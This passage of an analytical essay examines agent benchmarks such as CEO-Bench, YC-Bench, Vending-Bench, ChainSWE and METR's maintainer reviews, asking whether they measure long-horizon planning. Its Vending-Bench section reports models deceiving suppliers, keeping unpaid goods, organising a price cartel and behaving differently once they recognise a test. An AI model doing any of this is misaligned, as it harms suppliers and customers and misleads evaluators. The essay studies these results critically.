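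The simulator contains 26 groups of customers, and each customer follows a fixed rule. At price C, the customer accepts a subscription only if its perceived quality is at least

Q_required(C) = q_min + (q_max − q_min) × ψ(C / c)

Here c is the most the customer would pay per month, q_min and q_max are the lowest and highest quality the customer demands, and ψ is a score between about 0 and 1 that rises with the price. The agent observes only sign-ups, cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network, while c, q_min and q_max remain hidden.

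Customers reconsider on their billing day, so a bad decision can take weeks to show. If cancellations jump three weeks after a price rise, the cause may be the price, overloaded servers that lowered perceived quality, or a competitor that raised customers' expectations. The competitor also reacts to the agent. Its adaptive moves raise expectations by a random 20% to 50% of the agent's quality improvement so far. It is slower to catch up with improvements aimed at one group of customers.

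Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran 16 models three times each. The table shows some of their July 2026 results, which do not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

| Agent | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Final cash, best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,346 | 500 |
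| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,126 | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $43,598 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,260 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 | 36 |
| Rule-based program | – | $15,756,408 | 500 |

Only the top three models finished their best run with more than $1 million. Nine others ended their best run with less than they started with, and four went bankrupt every time. The three models that never went bankrupt each lost more than 60% of their capital, so avoiding bankruptcy did not indicate a good strategy. The best-run figures also overstate typical performance. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two.

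The program that beat them all used no language model. It kept prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed, concentrated advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusted server capacity to recent demand. The comparison favors the program, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the best one, while each agent had to find its strategy as it went along. Still, a nearly fixed strategy was enough to beat every agent in a world built to require constant adaptation. The agents may therefore have had more trouble identifying valuable customers early than revising their plans later. Their spending fits this interpretation. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

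The comparison with the program differs between versions of the study, though. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes the first version, in which Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the program, which scored $15.76 million in both versions. Some of Fable 5's requests had gone to Opus 4.8 instead, but that can't explain why GPT-5.5's best result fell to $33,260 a month later. Any conclusion from either version about whether agents can beat a simple program relies on the best of three runs in one edition of one simulator.

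Final cash is also an odd goal for a company. Opus 4.8 had no customers left midway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Fable 5 kept its customers to the end. It finished only $1.3 million ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but an owner would much rather have Fable 5's company on day 501. Even Fable 5 planned around the closing date, which was sensible for the score but would be terrible for a company that had to keep operating. A forecasting script it wrote on day 469 cut weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks.

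The closing date may also help explain another of the study's findings. When Chen, Narasimhan and Liu shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with, and they took this as a sign that most models are weak even at short-term goals. But a company without customers has to spend before it can earn, and 50 days may be too short for a sound investment to pay off, as with the four-month test of the $50,000 product. GPT-5.5 made a profit in the first version, so we know it was possible there. Since no model did so in the 50-day version, it's hard to know whether the losses came from the agents' decisions or the shorter time limit.

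The scaffold also made a large difference. Every agent in the table used the same simple scaffold, with a command line and tools for reading and editing files. At the start of each simulated week, it erased the agent's action history and kept only the instructions and an editable memory file. The researchers then ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, their developers' coding scaffolds. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less money. The researchers suspect the cause was the products' built-in instructions, which are meant for software engineering. If so, an agent can look like a poor long-term planner because its scaffold's instructions lead it to finish quickly.

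### A year with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) hides much less, which makes the agent's failures easier to interpret. The agent has $200,000, eight employees whom it can't replace, and one simulated year. It accepts contracts from six clients and assigns employees to the work, and wages rise with every completed task. Good work builds trust with a client, which can halve the effort needed for that client's later tasks, but it slightly reduces trust with the other clients.

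The main hidden fact is that about 35% of clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a task from one of them, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. Failure costs 35% of the advertised fee.

Identifying dishonest clients shouldn't be hard. If their tasks always fail and honest clients' tasks fail one time in five, one failure raises the probability that a client is dishonest from 35% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2), or 73%. A second consecutive failure raises it to 93%. An agent can also detect a dishonest client on the first task by comparing the amount of work before and after accepting it. The instructions warned that not all clients were reliable and recommended checking their history.

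Twelve models ran the company three times each, with different random seeds. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Two more models made a profit, and the other seven ended below $200,000. Half of the models accepted tasks from dishonest clients more often than an agent choosing at random would have. In two-thirds of runs, the agent never mentioned a list of clients to avoid in its notes.

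Notes mattered because the agent could see only its last 20 turns and whatever it had written on a scratchpad. Opus 4.6 rewrote its scratchpad about 34 times per run and had usually listed the dishonest clients by turn 25, but in one run it accepted a task in August from a client on its list. Grok 4.20 wrote accurate warnings to itself, then took a task from a client with a success rate of zero when it had only enough money for six more days.

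Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a correct formula for whether a deadline was feasible and wrote down a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. It averaged seven tasks at once over the run and finished with $103,000 on average. He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. However, the standard instructions told every agent to run several tasks at once when possible, though they also warned that employees would then split their time. Sonnet may therefore have been following bad advice as well as breaking its own rule.

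These failures give some support to premise 3. Pollack and Horty counted deciding which commitments to keep as part of planning, and here agents formed good policies and then dropped them without reason. A test that required only a written strategy would have missed this. But hidden information isn't always the cause of a low score in YC-Bench. Many tasks failed because the agent assigned too few employees or the wrong ones, although it could look up both the amount of work and each employee's speed. A PDDL-style puzzle could have tested the ability to assign employees correctly.

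A profit does not always reflect much planning. Gemini 3 Flash issued the same four commands every turn, wrote roughly two notes per run and accepted 12 tasks from dishonest clients, all of which failed. It still averaged $394,000 because it completed enough ordinary work to cover the losses.

### The simulated vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a year to make money from one vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. Suppliers may overcharge or try to substitute something worse than they promised. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that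 an older model, GPT-5.1, paid a supplier before settling what it was buying, then learned that the supplier had closed.

Current models do far better here than in CEO-Bench. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with an average of $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese media report on the results. GPT-6 Sol had averaged $14,428 in September. The best agents thus turn $500 into about thirty times as much. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make much more, roughly $63,000, though this is not a score that a person has achieved.

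The contrast with CEO-Bench is probably due partly to the timing of feedback. An agent that sets a bad price in Vending-Bench sees its sales drop the next day, as He et al. point out. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu add that an agent there can build up its gains fairly steadily, whereas the company in their simulation has to make large investments that pay off much later. A high balance in Vending-Bench is good evidence that an agent can stay organized through thousands of messages and find another supplier when one fails, but weaker evidence that it can stick to a costly plan for months before any results arrive.

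Some of the money also comes from behavior no owner should want. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories for negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. The score counts only the bank balance, so a dollar gained this way counts as much as one gained by careful ordering.

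### What a simulation keeps and what it invents

The obvious advantage of a simulated business is that a tester can run the same company again with a different model, scaffold or competitor. Fable 5's best 500-day run cost $265 in model fees. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu varied the competitor in runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results generally improved as they weakened the competitor, and improved greatly when they removed it. Peng and colleagues want this kind of controlled comparison for diagnosis, and nobody can carry it out on a real market.

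A simulator's designers also know the facts that the agent has to discover. In CEO-Bench, each customer group responds best to one of several advertising channels, and an agent that guesses at random would put 20% of its spending there. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 put in a larger share than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in a smaller one. The agents also had to predict their cash four weeks ahead, and the two Claude models made much smaller errors in the early weeks. These measures help separate an agent that understood its market from one that got lucky. For a real company, a tester could check the forecasts but would have no list of the best channels. The study also counted how often an agent wrote "if" in its notes, which is much weaker evidence of planning.

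Designers of simulated worlds have to invent the customers, the prices and the consequences of every action. CEO-Bench represents the product only by a number for its quality, because its designers found no reliable way to judge ideas for new features. An agent therefore can't succeed by thinking of a better product, which is how many real startups succeed. The simulation also leaves out legal compliance, security and fundraising. Vending-Bench uses language models as suppliers, which allows free conversation, but Chen, Narasimhan and Liu object that such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Their own fixed rules avoid this problem but make the simulated world narrower.

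A simulator also reflects its designers' idea of good strategy. The best agents in YC-Bench concentrated early on one or two clients, because trust reduced the work. A real company that depends on one client is in danger if that client goes bankrupt or changes its mind. YC-Bench doesn't simulate these events, so the agents got the benefit of concentration without its main risk. An agent that spread its work across several clients as a precaution would have scored worse, even though many owners would call that prudent.

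### The case against the strong conclusion

These tests are repeatable but still include hidden facts, delayed results and, in CEO-Bench, a changing market. YC-Bench showed, without using a real client, that agents abandon their own plans, which counts against the strong conclusion. Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run rival machines at the same location, simulates the inventory, wallet, customers and competitors requested on the Latent Space podcast. A defender of the strong conclusion has to explain why these need to be real.

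Part of the answer is that the simulations leave open only some of what premise 2 describes. The agent lacks information, but its goal, its tools and the grading are fixed. Andon Labs even made the goal clearer in the second Vending-Bench, to specify exactly what agents should optimize. These tests include nothing like the delivery owner's unstated priorities.

A simulated world contains only surprises that its designer thought of. A competitor in CEO-Bench can raise customers' expectations at a bad moment, but it can't sue the company or offer to buy it. A model may also have read about the surprises in advance. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the original paper how the simulator calculates sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale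 prices, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks only partly explains this result. To that extent, the score reflects how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and it might behave differently in a real shop.

A simulated world can surprise an agent even if its designer knows all the rules, which weakens the objection. Similarly, an exam can test how well students handle unfamiliar problems even though the examiner knows every question. Simple rules can also produce behavior that nobody programmed, especially when several agents interact. In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to rivals that had run short.

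Designers can also base simulated problems on what happens in real businesses. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench after its experience with real vending machines, including Project Vend, the shop Anthropic set up with the company as a next step after the original simulation. Once a problem is in the simulator, anyone can test a hundred agents on it, but somebody first had to put an agent in charge of a real machine and see what went wrong. Deployment is therefore better at finding problems that no designer has imagined, even if a simulation can later test more reliably how well agents plan around them.

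## Long tasks: accumulated errors or a failure to plan?

Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, and they would fall even for an agent with no weakness in planning, so the fall alone doesn't show that agents can't plan far ahead, though people often take it as a sign of this. If the delivery agent has a 98% chance of getting through any single day without a serious mistake, it has only about a 55% chance of getting through a 30-day month without one, even if the last day is no harder than the first. To learn whether poor planning causes further failures, a tester has to calculate how often ordinary errors alone would cause the agent to fail. This matters for premise 4 because the calculation may show that short tests predict results on long work better than they seem to.

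### How ordinary errors add up

A task with n stages succeeds with probability pⁿ if each stage succeeds with probability p, a mistake at one stage doesn't change the odds at another, and the agent can't repair mistakes. This probability first falls below some level s when n reaches ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up. The table shows how much small differences in p matter.

| Success at each stage | Success over 20 stages | Success over 100 stages | Stages needed to fall below 50% |
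|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a short test, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same 50% success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing. The same effect means that a model's time horizon can grow a great deal without any improvement in planning.

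Real agents violate all the assumptions behind pⁿ. Some stages are harder than others, mistakes affect later stages, and agents often notice and fix their mistakes. Peng and colleagues therefore use the formula only as a starting point, to show how steeply success rates can fall even without any special fault.

### Three causes of decline and how to separate them

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. It may also contain harder stages, or the agent's earlier work may make its later work harder. Peng and colleagues propose a different control for each of these possible causes of failure.

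A tester can find the effect of having more chances to err by measuring success at each stage separately and combining the results into a prediction for the whole task. Only a success rate below that prediction needs another explanation.

If the month of deliveries includes the week before Christmas and the one-day tests were all in March, the comparison is unfair because the long task has harder stages. The tester should choose stages for the short and long versions that the agent handles about equally well when it attempts each one separately. Peng and colleagues want testers to measure this difficulty instead of relying on a person's label of "easy" or "hard", since the same change to a program may be easy when a failing test points to the fault and difficult when the only feedback comes at the end.

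The difficulty of a single stage can matter more than anything else. In *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026), agents took over software projects partway through. They had to work out from a long record of past conversations which requirements still applied, then make a requested change. They delivered a complete, correct result in 4.95% of cases. When they were given a correct statement of what the project should now do, the rate rose only to 8.11%. Their programs nearly always ran and rarely broke older functions, but only 9% passed the tests for the new request. Keeping track of the requirements was a problem, but most of the failures remained when the agents no longer had to do it.

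To test whether earlier work makes later work harder, a tester can have the agent attempt the same later stage with its full record, a summary or no history, or after the tester fixes its earlier mistakes. Observing long runs isn't enough to establish this. Peng and colleagues cite a set of very long programming tasks in which agents sometimes compressed their own history partway through. None of the 71 runs with compression passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have lost vital information, or it may have happened most often in runs that were already going badly.

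The number of steps an agent takes is a misleading measure of task length in such comparisons. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Long runs therefore fail more often partly because failures add steps.

Peng and colleagues recommend reporting two numbers instead: the dependency depth and the number of separately checkable stages, which they call work exposure. A tester can see the effect of dependence by varying depth while keeping the number and difficulty of stages about the same. But both numbers depend on how someone chooses to divide the task. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) estimates depth experimentally, by limiting the number of turns an agent may take and finding the smallest limit at which it still passes the task. An agent can make independent changes in a single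 turn, but it must wait for a result before acting on that result, so the smallest limit is roughly the number of turns that must happen in order.

### Calculating the horizon residual

To calculate the horizon residual, the tester first divides the task into stages with a clear condition for passing each one, such as "the new data format loads correctly". For each stage, the tester prepares a checkpoint, a starting state in which all the earlier stages are already complete. The same agent, with the same scaffold, then attempts the stage from there many times. Its success rate at stage i is

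q_i = Pr(stage i succeeds | all earlier stages succeeded, checkpoint I)

where I covers everything the tester supplies: the state of the files, the visible history, any extra information and the budget. If the task follows one fixed path and every stage is necessary, the predicted success rate for the whole task is the product

P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

An agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should finish both 72% of the time. The tester then lets the agent attempt the whole task without interruption, records its success rate as P_observed, and calculates

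Γ_H = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to make four independent repairs to a program. It succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint, so it should complete all four 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41, and its success rate is about a quarter of the predicted rate. Without this calculation, someone might attribute the whole 90% failure rate to the length of the task, although the success rates on the separate repairs already imply a 59% failure rate.

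A positive residual means complete runs succeed less often than predicted from the separate tests. A residual near zero means the prediction was about right, but the agent may still perform poorly. For example, an agent that manages each of the four repairs half the time and all four 6% of the time has a residual near zero. A negative residual means the agent does better in complete runs than predicted, perhaps because it learns something at one stage that helps at the next.

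Because the residual is a logarithm, it can be divided among the stages. If r_i is the success rate at stage i in complete runs that have passed every earlier stage, then the residual is the sum of ln(q_i / r_i) over all stages. In the repair example, the four terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third term is the largest and corresponds to a fall in success at that repair from 80% to about 44%. The third repair is therefore a good place to start investigating, but the cause may lie earlier. The agent could have damaged a file during the first repair and not needed it again until the third.

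A positive residual also doesn't show that poor planning was the cause. The agent may have lost track of its goal, become distracted by a long record of tool output, skipped a check, or failed to recover from an early slip. To choose between such explanations, the tester has to change one condition, for example by clearing the history or supplying an explicit plan, and recalculate both the prediction and the result under the new conditions.

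Multiplying stage success rates can also give the wrong prediction when a task has several good solutions, because a checkpoint built from one solution may not fit an agent that chose another. The same problem arises when agents can retry or recover. Suppose a final check in the complete run reveals any failed repair, and the agent gets one more attempt at each, again with an 80% chance of success. Each repair now succeeds 96% of the time, and all four succeed 85% of the time. The residual falls to about −0.73, but only because the separate tests allowed no second attempt. For such tasks, Peng and colleagues recommend a simulation that estimates how the agent moves from one state to another, including back to earlier stages.

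Estimating the residual takes a lot of data, even in simple cases. With 20 attempts at each of the four repairs and 20 complete runs, the approximate formula gives a standard error of about 0.71, half the size of the residual. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the complete runs, only two of which would have succeeded. If no agent ever finishes a benchmark, the formula can't be used because it would require dividing by zero.

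### When agents build on their own work

Software suits these comparisons because a tester can restore an earlier version of a program exactly. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) assembled 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains have three bugs, and the fixes within a chain change overlapping files, functions or classes. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted the chains under two main conditions. In one, the testers applied the developers' correct fixes for all the earlier bugs before each new attempt. In the other, the agent continued from the code it had left but started a new conversation for each bug.

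The models fixed 58.9% of bugs on average when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. Having more chances to err can't explain this gap, because both figures are success rates per bug, and under pⁿ that rate stays the same at every stage. Harder later bugs can't explain it either. When GPT-5.5 started from correct code, it fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, so the later bugs were somewhat easier. When it worked on its own code, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%.

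Jin and colleagues found that agents caused later failures both by making unnecessary edits and by leaving out necessary ones. In one project, the correct fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed. In another project, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later fix then failed because the supporting changes were missing. Among failures the researchers could trace to one shared file, omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one.

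The agents saw one bug report at a time and could not know what was coming next, so the omissions are not clear evidence of bad planning, even though a good engineer leaves a program ready for future work. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of the failures may come from later tests that depend on requirements nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports.

When the agents kept their conversation from one bug to the next, their average success rate was 36.9%, almost the same as when they started a new conversation each time. This suggests that forgetting was not the main problem, since remembering how they wrote a faulty fix doesn't remove the fault from the code. Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited from keeping the conversation, with its success rate rising from 42.2% to 46.8%.

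The results for whole chains are surprisingly different. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when each attempt began from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked on their own code. The 20.0% is the share of chains in which separate attempts all succeeded, so it can serve as the prediction for complete chains that Peng and colleagues think ChainSWE lacks. The horizon residual is then ln(20.0 / 17.0), or only about 0.16. It was negative in two of the 21 combinations of model and conversation management that Jin and colleagues tested. In one of these, GPT-5.5 completed 23 chains from separate starts and 25 in sequence when the scaffold summarized its history.

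The success rate per bug fell by more than a third while the success rate per chain hardly changed, so most of the lost fixes must have been in chains that contained a failure anyway. Across 100 chains, the agents fixed about 179 bugs when given correct code and 111 when working from their own. Completed chains account for about 60 of the fixes in the first case and 51 in the second. In the remaining chains, the number of fixes fell by half, from roughly 120 to 60. One failed fix thus tended to lead to more failures, whereas agents that had succeeded so far did nearly as well as when they were given correct code.

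The residual doesn't measure this damage because it includes only stages that follow an unbroken run of successes. That is reasonable for a migration that is useless unless every part works. But the owner of a delivery service would care whether one bad Monday ruined the rest of the week, so success per stage is more useful there.

The value of 0.16 is also uncertain. ChainSWE took its tests from existing benchmarks, and Peng and colleagues cite an audit of coding results that disagreed with inherited tests in 32.4% of cases but with purpose-written tests in only 1.4%. Errors on that scale could hide or create a small residual. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half the bugs when starting from correct code. This sensibly excluded bugs that were too hard, but it means the drop in ordinary maintenance could be larger or smaller.

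### Adding features to a growing program

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger pieces of work. It divided the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent new feature or improvement, and recorded which ones depended on others. Agents either attempted each milestone separately, starting from the correct version of the program, or worked through a whole project, building on their own code. Scores were above 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work.

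These percentages are scores that combine recall and precision, not success rates. Each milestone has two kinds of tests, those that should begin to pass and those that already passed and should continue to. Recall is the share of the first kind that the agent gets to pass. Precision is roughly the number of tests it fixes divided by the number it fixes or breaks. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and more than 6,000 to preserve. An agent that fixed all 17 but broke 50 others would have perfect recall, a precision of about 26%, and a score of 42%, even though it had broken fewer than 1% of the older tests.

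A low score can therefore come from one mistake with wide effects, and an early mistake can make tests fail at many later milestones. The results fit this description. As the work went on, agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but precision soon stopped improving. At best, 13.37% of milestones passed every test, a share much lower than the scores, and most of those that passed came early in a project or had little earlier work to build on. The scores aren't probabilities, so multiplying them wouldn't validly predict the result for a complete project, and the horizon residual can't be calculated from them.

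The test deliberately leaves out a large part of planning, because the testers' own program decides which milestones are available and unlocks new ones as the agent finishes earlier ones. The agent also receives a detailed specification, averaging more than 1,300 words. It still has to decide how to design each feature, when to test and whether to repair old faults before moving on. Agents that kept rewriting the same files and rarely ran tests tended to score worst. These agents were bad at monitoring their own work, which Pollack and Horty's broad definition counts as part of planning. However, Deng and colleagues observed these habits without changing them, so the habits may be partly a response to code that was already failing.

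### Failure when the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task by giving models both the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out. The models only had to execute one simple step after another, but their performance still declined as the tasks grew longer. A model can therefore fail at a long task even when it does not have to plan.

The decline came partly from the models' own earlier mistakes, not only from having more chances to err. The researchers edited the model's record of its past answers, replacing correct ones with wrong ones or the reverse, while keeping the format and number of turns the same. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it and allowed them to execute much longer tasks.

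This is strong evidence that a model's own errors can cause further errors, because only the errors in the record changed. It is weaker evidence about agents doing real work. Peng and colleagues note that such an artificial task can't show how common or how large the effect is in open-ended use. The effect also can't account for most of the drop in ChainSWE, where agents did just as badly when they started a new conversation for each bug, so that they could see their faulty code but not the exchanges in which they had written it.

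### Everyday projects

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) extended the comparison beyond programming. Agents carry out 32 everyday projects, based on requests from people of varied backgrounds, in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later parts of a project depend on earlier decisions, calculations or documents, and a project can take thousands of steps. Programs and written criteria determine whether each subtask is complete. The best agent fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a more elaborate one, but no agent finished a whole project.

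The fact that no agent finished a project shows little about long-range planning. If a project had just five subtasks, and an agent completed each with an independent probability of 38.5%, it would finish fewer than one project in a hundred. A separate experiment by Chua is more informative. Agents attempted some of the subtasks alone, under the same grading criteria, and did substantially better than on the same subtasks within complete projects. As in ChainSWE, something about the longer task made the individual subtasks harder.

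Agents may have done worse within projects because of their earlier mistakes, or because they had to remember more and divide their attention. Planning may also have played a part, since an agent given a whole project has to decide what to do next, which a separate subtask already specifies. Peng and colleagues warn that checkpoints can give away this kind of information. They suggest running long tasks both with the stages listed and with only the final goal. If agents do much better with the list, the difference is an estimate of how much they lose by having to find the stages themselves.

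### The consequence for premise 4

Premise 4 is that success when the goal, information, actions and grading are fixed does not reliably predict success when they are open. In both the short and long versions of ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, the testers set the tasks and graded them automatically, yet agents did far worse at the same work when they had to build on what they had done before. Some of the gap between good scores on short tests and poor results over a month in a real business therefore probably comes from the length of the work and its dependence on earlier steps, not from open-endedness. Testers can measure this part of the gap with controlled, repeatable tasks.

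Premise 4 is only that the prediction fails, and the reason doesn't matter to a buyer who has just short test results. But the reason does matter to the larger argument, in which the failed prediction is grounds for turning to open-ended deployment. When dependence on earlier work causes the failure, a longer structured test would also reveal it, at less risk to customers.

These methods are much harder to apply to the part of the gap that comes from open-endedness. A horizon residual requires stages with agreed conditions for success and checkpoints that a tester can restore. The month of deliveries has few of either. The owner never decided how much lateness was acceptable, and a tester can't return the driver, the bridge and the annoyed customer to how they were on the ninth. A tester could still simulate a long month with a fixed goal and compare it with an equally long one in which the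 goal is vague and the agent has to ask for clarification. If the daily work were otherwise the same, the difference in results would fairly estimate how much the vagueness lowers performance.

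## Passing the test and doing the job

ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone used automatic tests to judge success. If such tests accept unusable work or reject good work, the scores are misleading however long the task is. Premise 4 therefore depends on how testers grade the work as well as on what the work demands.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats content validity, or how far a test's tasks cover every important aspect of an ability, as one part of construct validity. A checker for planning problems usually covers only the written requirements. The sixty-parcel checker could confirm that the vans meet every deadline, but it would also accept a plan that gives one driver eleven hours without a break or sends a van to a primary school just as the parents arrive. An experienced dispatcher would avoid both without being told. Finding such unwritten requirements is closer to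 planning than is guessing at priorities the owner never settled, because the information exists and a planner can include a step to get it.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Yet researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out.

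### Would a maintainer accept it?

Open-source software projects are a good place to compare a checker with a human judge because they use both. When someone submits a change, automatic tests run on it, and a maintainer, who helps run the project, decides whether to merge it.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on 18 real tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, and it passed those tests 38% of the time. METR then read one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

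None of the passing submissions was good enough to merge, but only four of the 15 had passed the tests. If half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time.

METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 Python projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 submissions by agents, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which were which.

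The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. An agent whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the agents' test-passing changes, and even after the adjustment, about half still counted as rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

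METR draws cautious conclusions from this study, which had few maintainers, one scaffold and small tasks, for which the human changes averaged about 17 lines. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the rejections reveal a limit on what agents can do. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

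A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents wrote to make a program faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine produced no significant gain or made things worse. METR therefore compared two imperfect standards, and the maintainers' rejection of a third of the human changes shows how much their decisions vary.

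### Which rejections show poor planning?

Reviewers may reject a change because of a bad plan, a coding mistake or a disagreement about style. The first METR study gives the most detail, and the table shows how many of the 15 submissions had each kind of problem. Two of the tasks needed no documentation.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
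| Too few tests for the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Faults in formatting or type declarations | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Missing documentation is the best candidate for a planning failure. METR didn't tell the agent to document its code, but both projects are thoroughly documented, so an agent that looked at a neighboring module could have found the requirement and added a step to its plan. Bad formatting is weaker evidence, because the instructions told the agent to run any automatic style checks. An agent that still submits badly formatted code has probably failed to carry out a step or check the result, rather than failed to think of it.

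Missing tests fall somewhere in between. The agent had instructions to test its solution and include the scripts it used, but maintainers of a large project expect a permanent set of tests. Weak testing is also common in everyday use. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) analyzed 86,156 changes agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones, so the tests could run without errors while establishing very little.

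Individual cases are harder to classify. For one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting characters such as emoji. The function worked, but it included unnecessary checks and didn't use a counting function that the project already had. The agent may not have looked for an existing function, which would be poor planning, or it may have found one and written its own code anyway. In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the developers' version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify which to do, and METR's reviewer was unsure which was right. A sensible plan would have been to ask for clarification, but nobody was available to give it.

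The March study sorted rejections into failures of the main function, damage to other code and poor code quality. Damage to other code could reflect a failure to think ahead or just an ordinary mistake. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer changes that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. So when maintainers rejected the newer models' work, its faults tended to be less serious.

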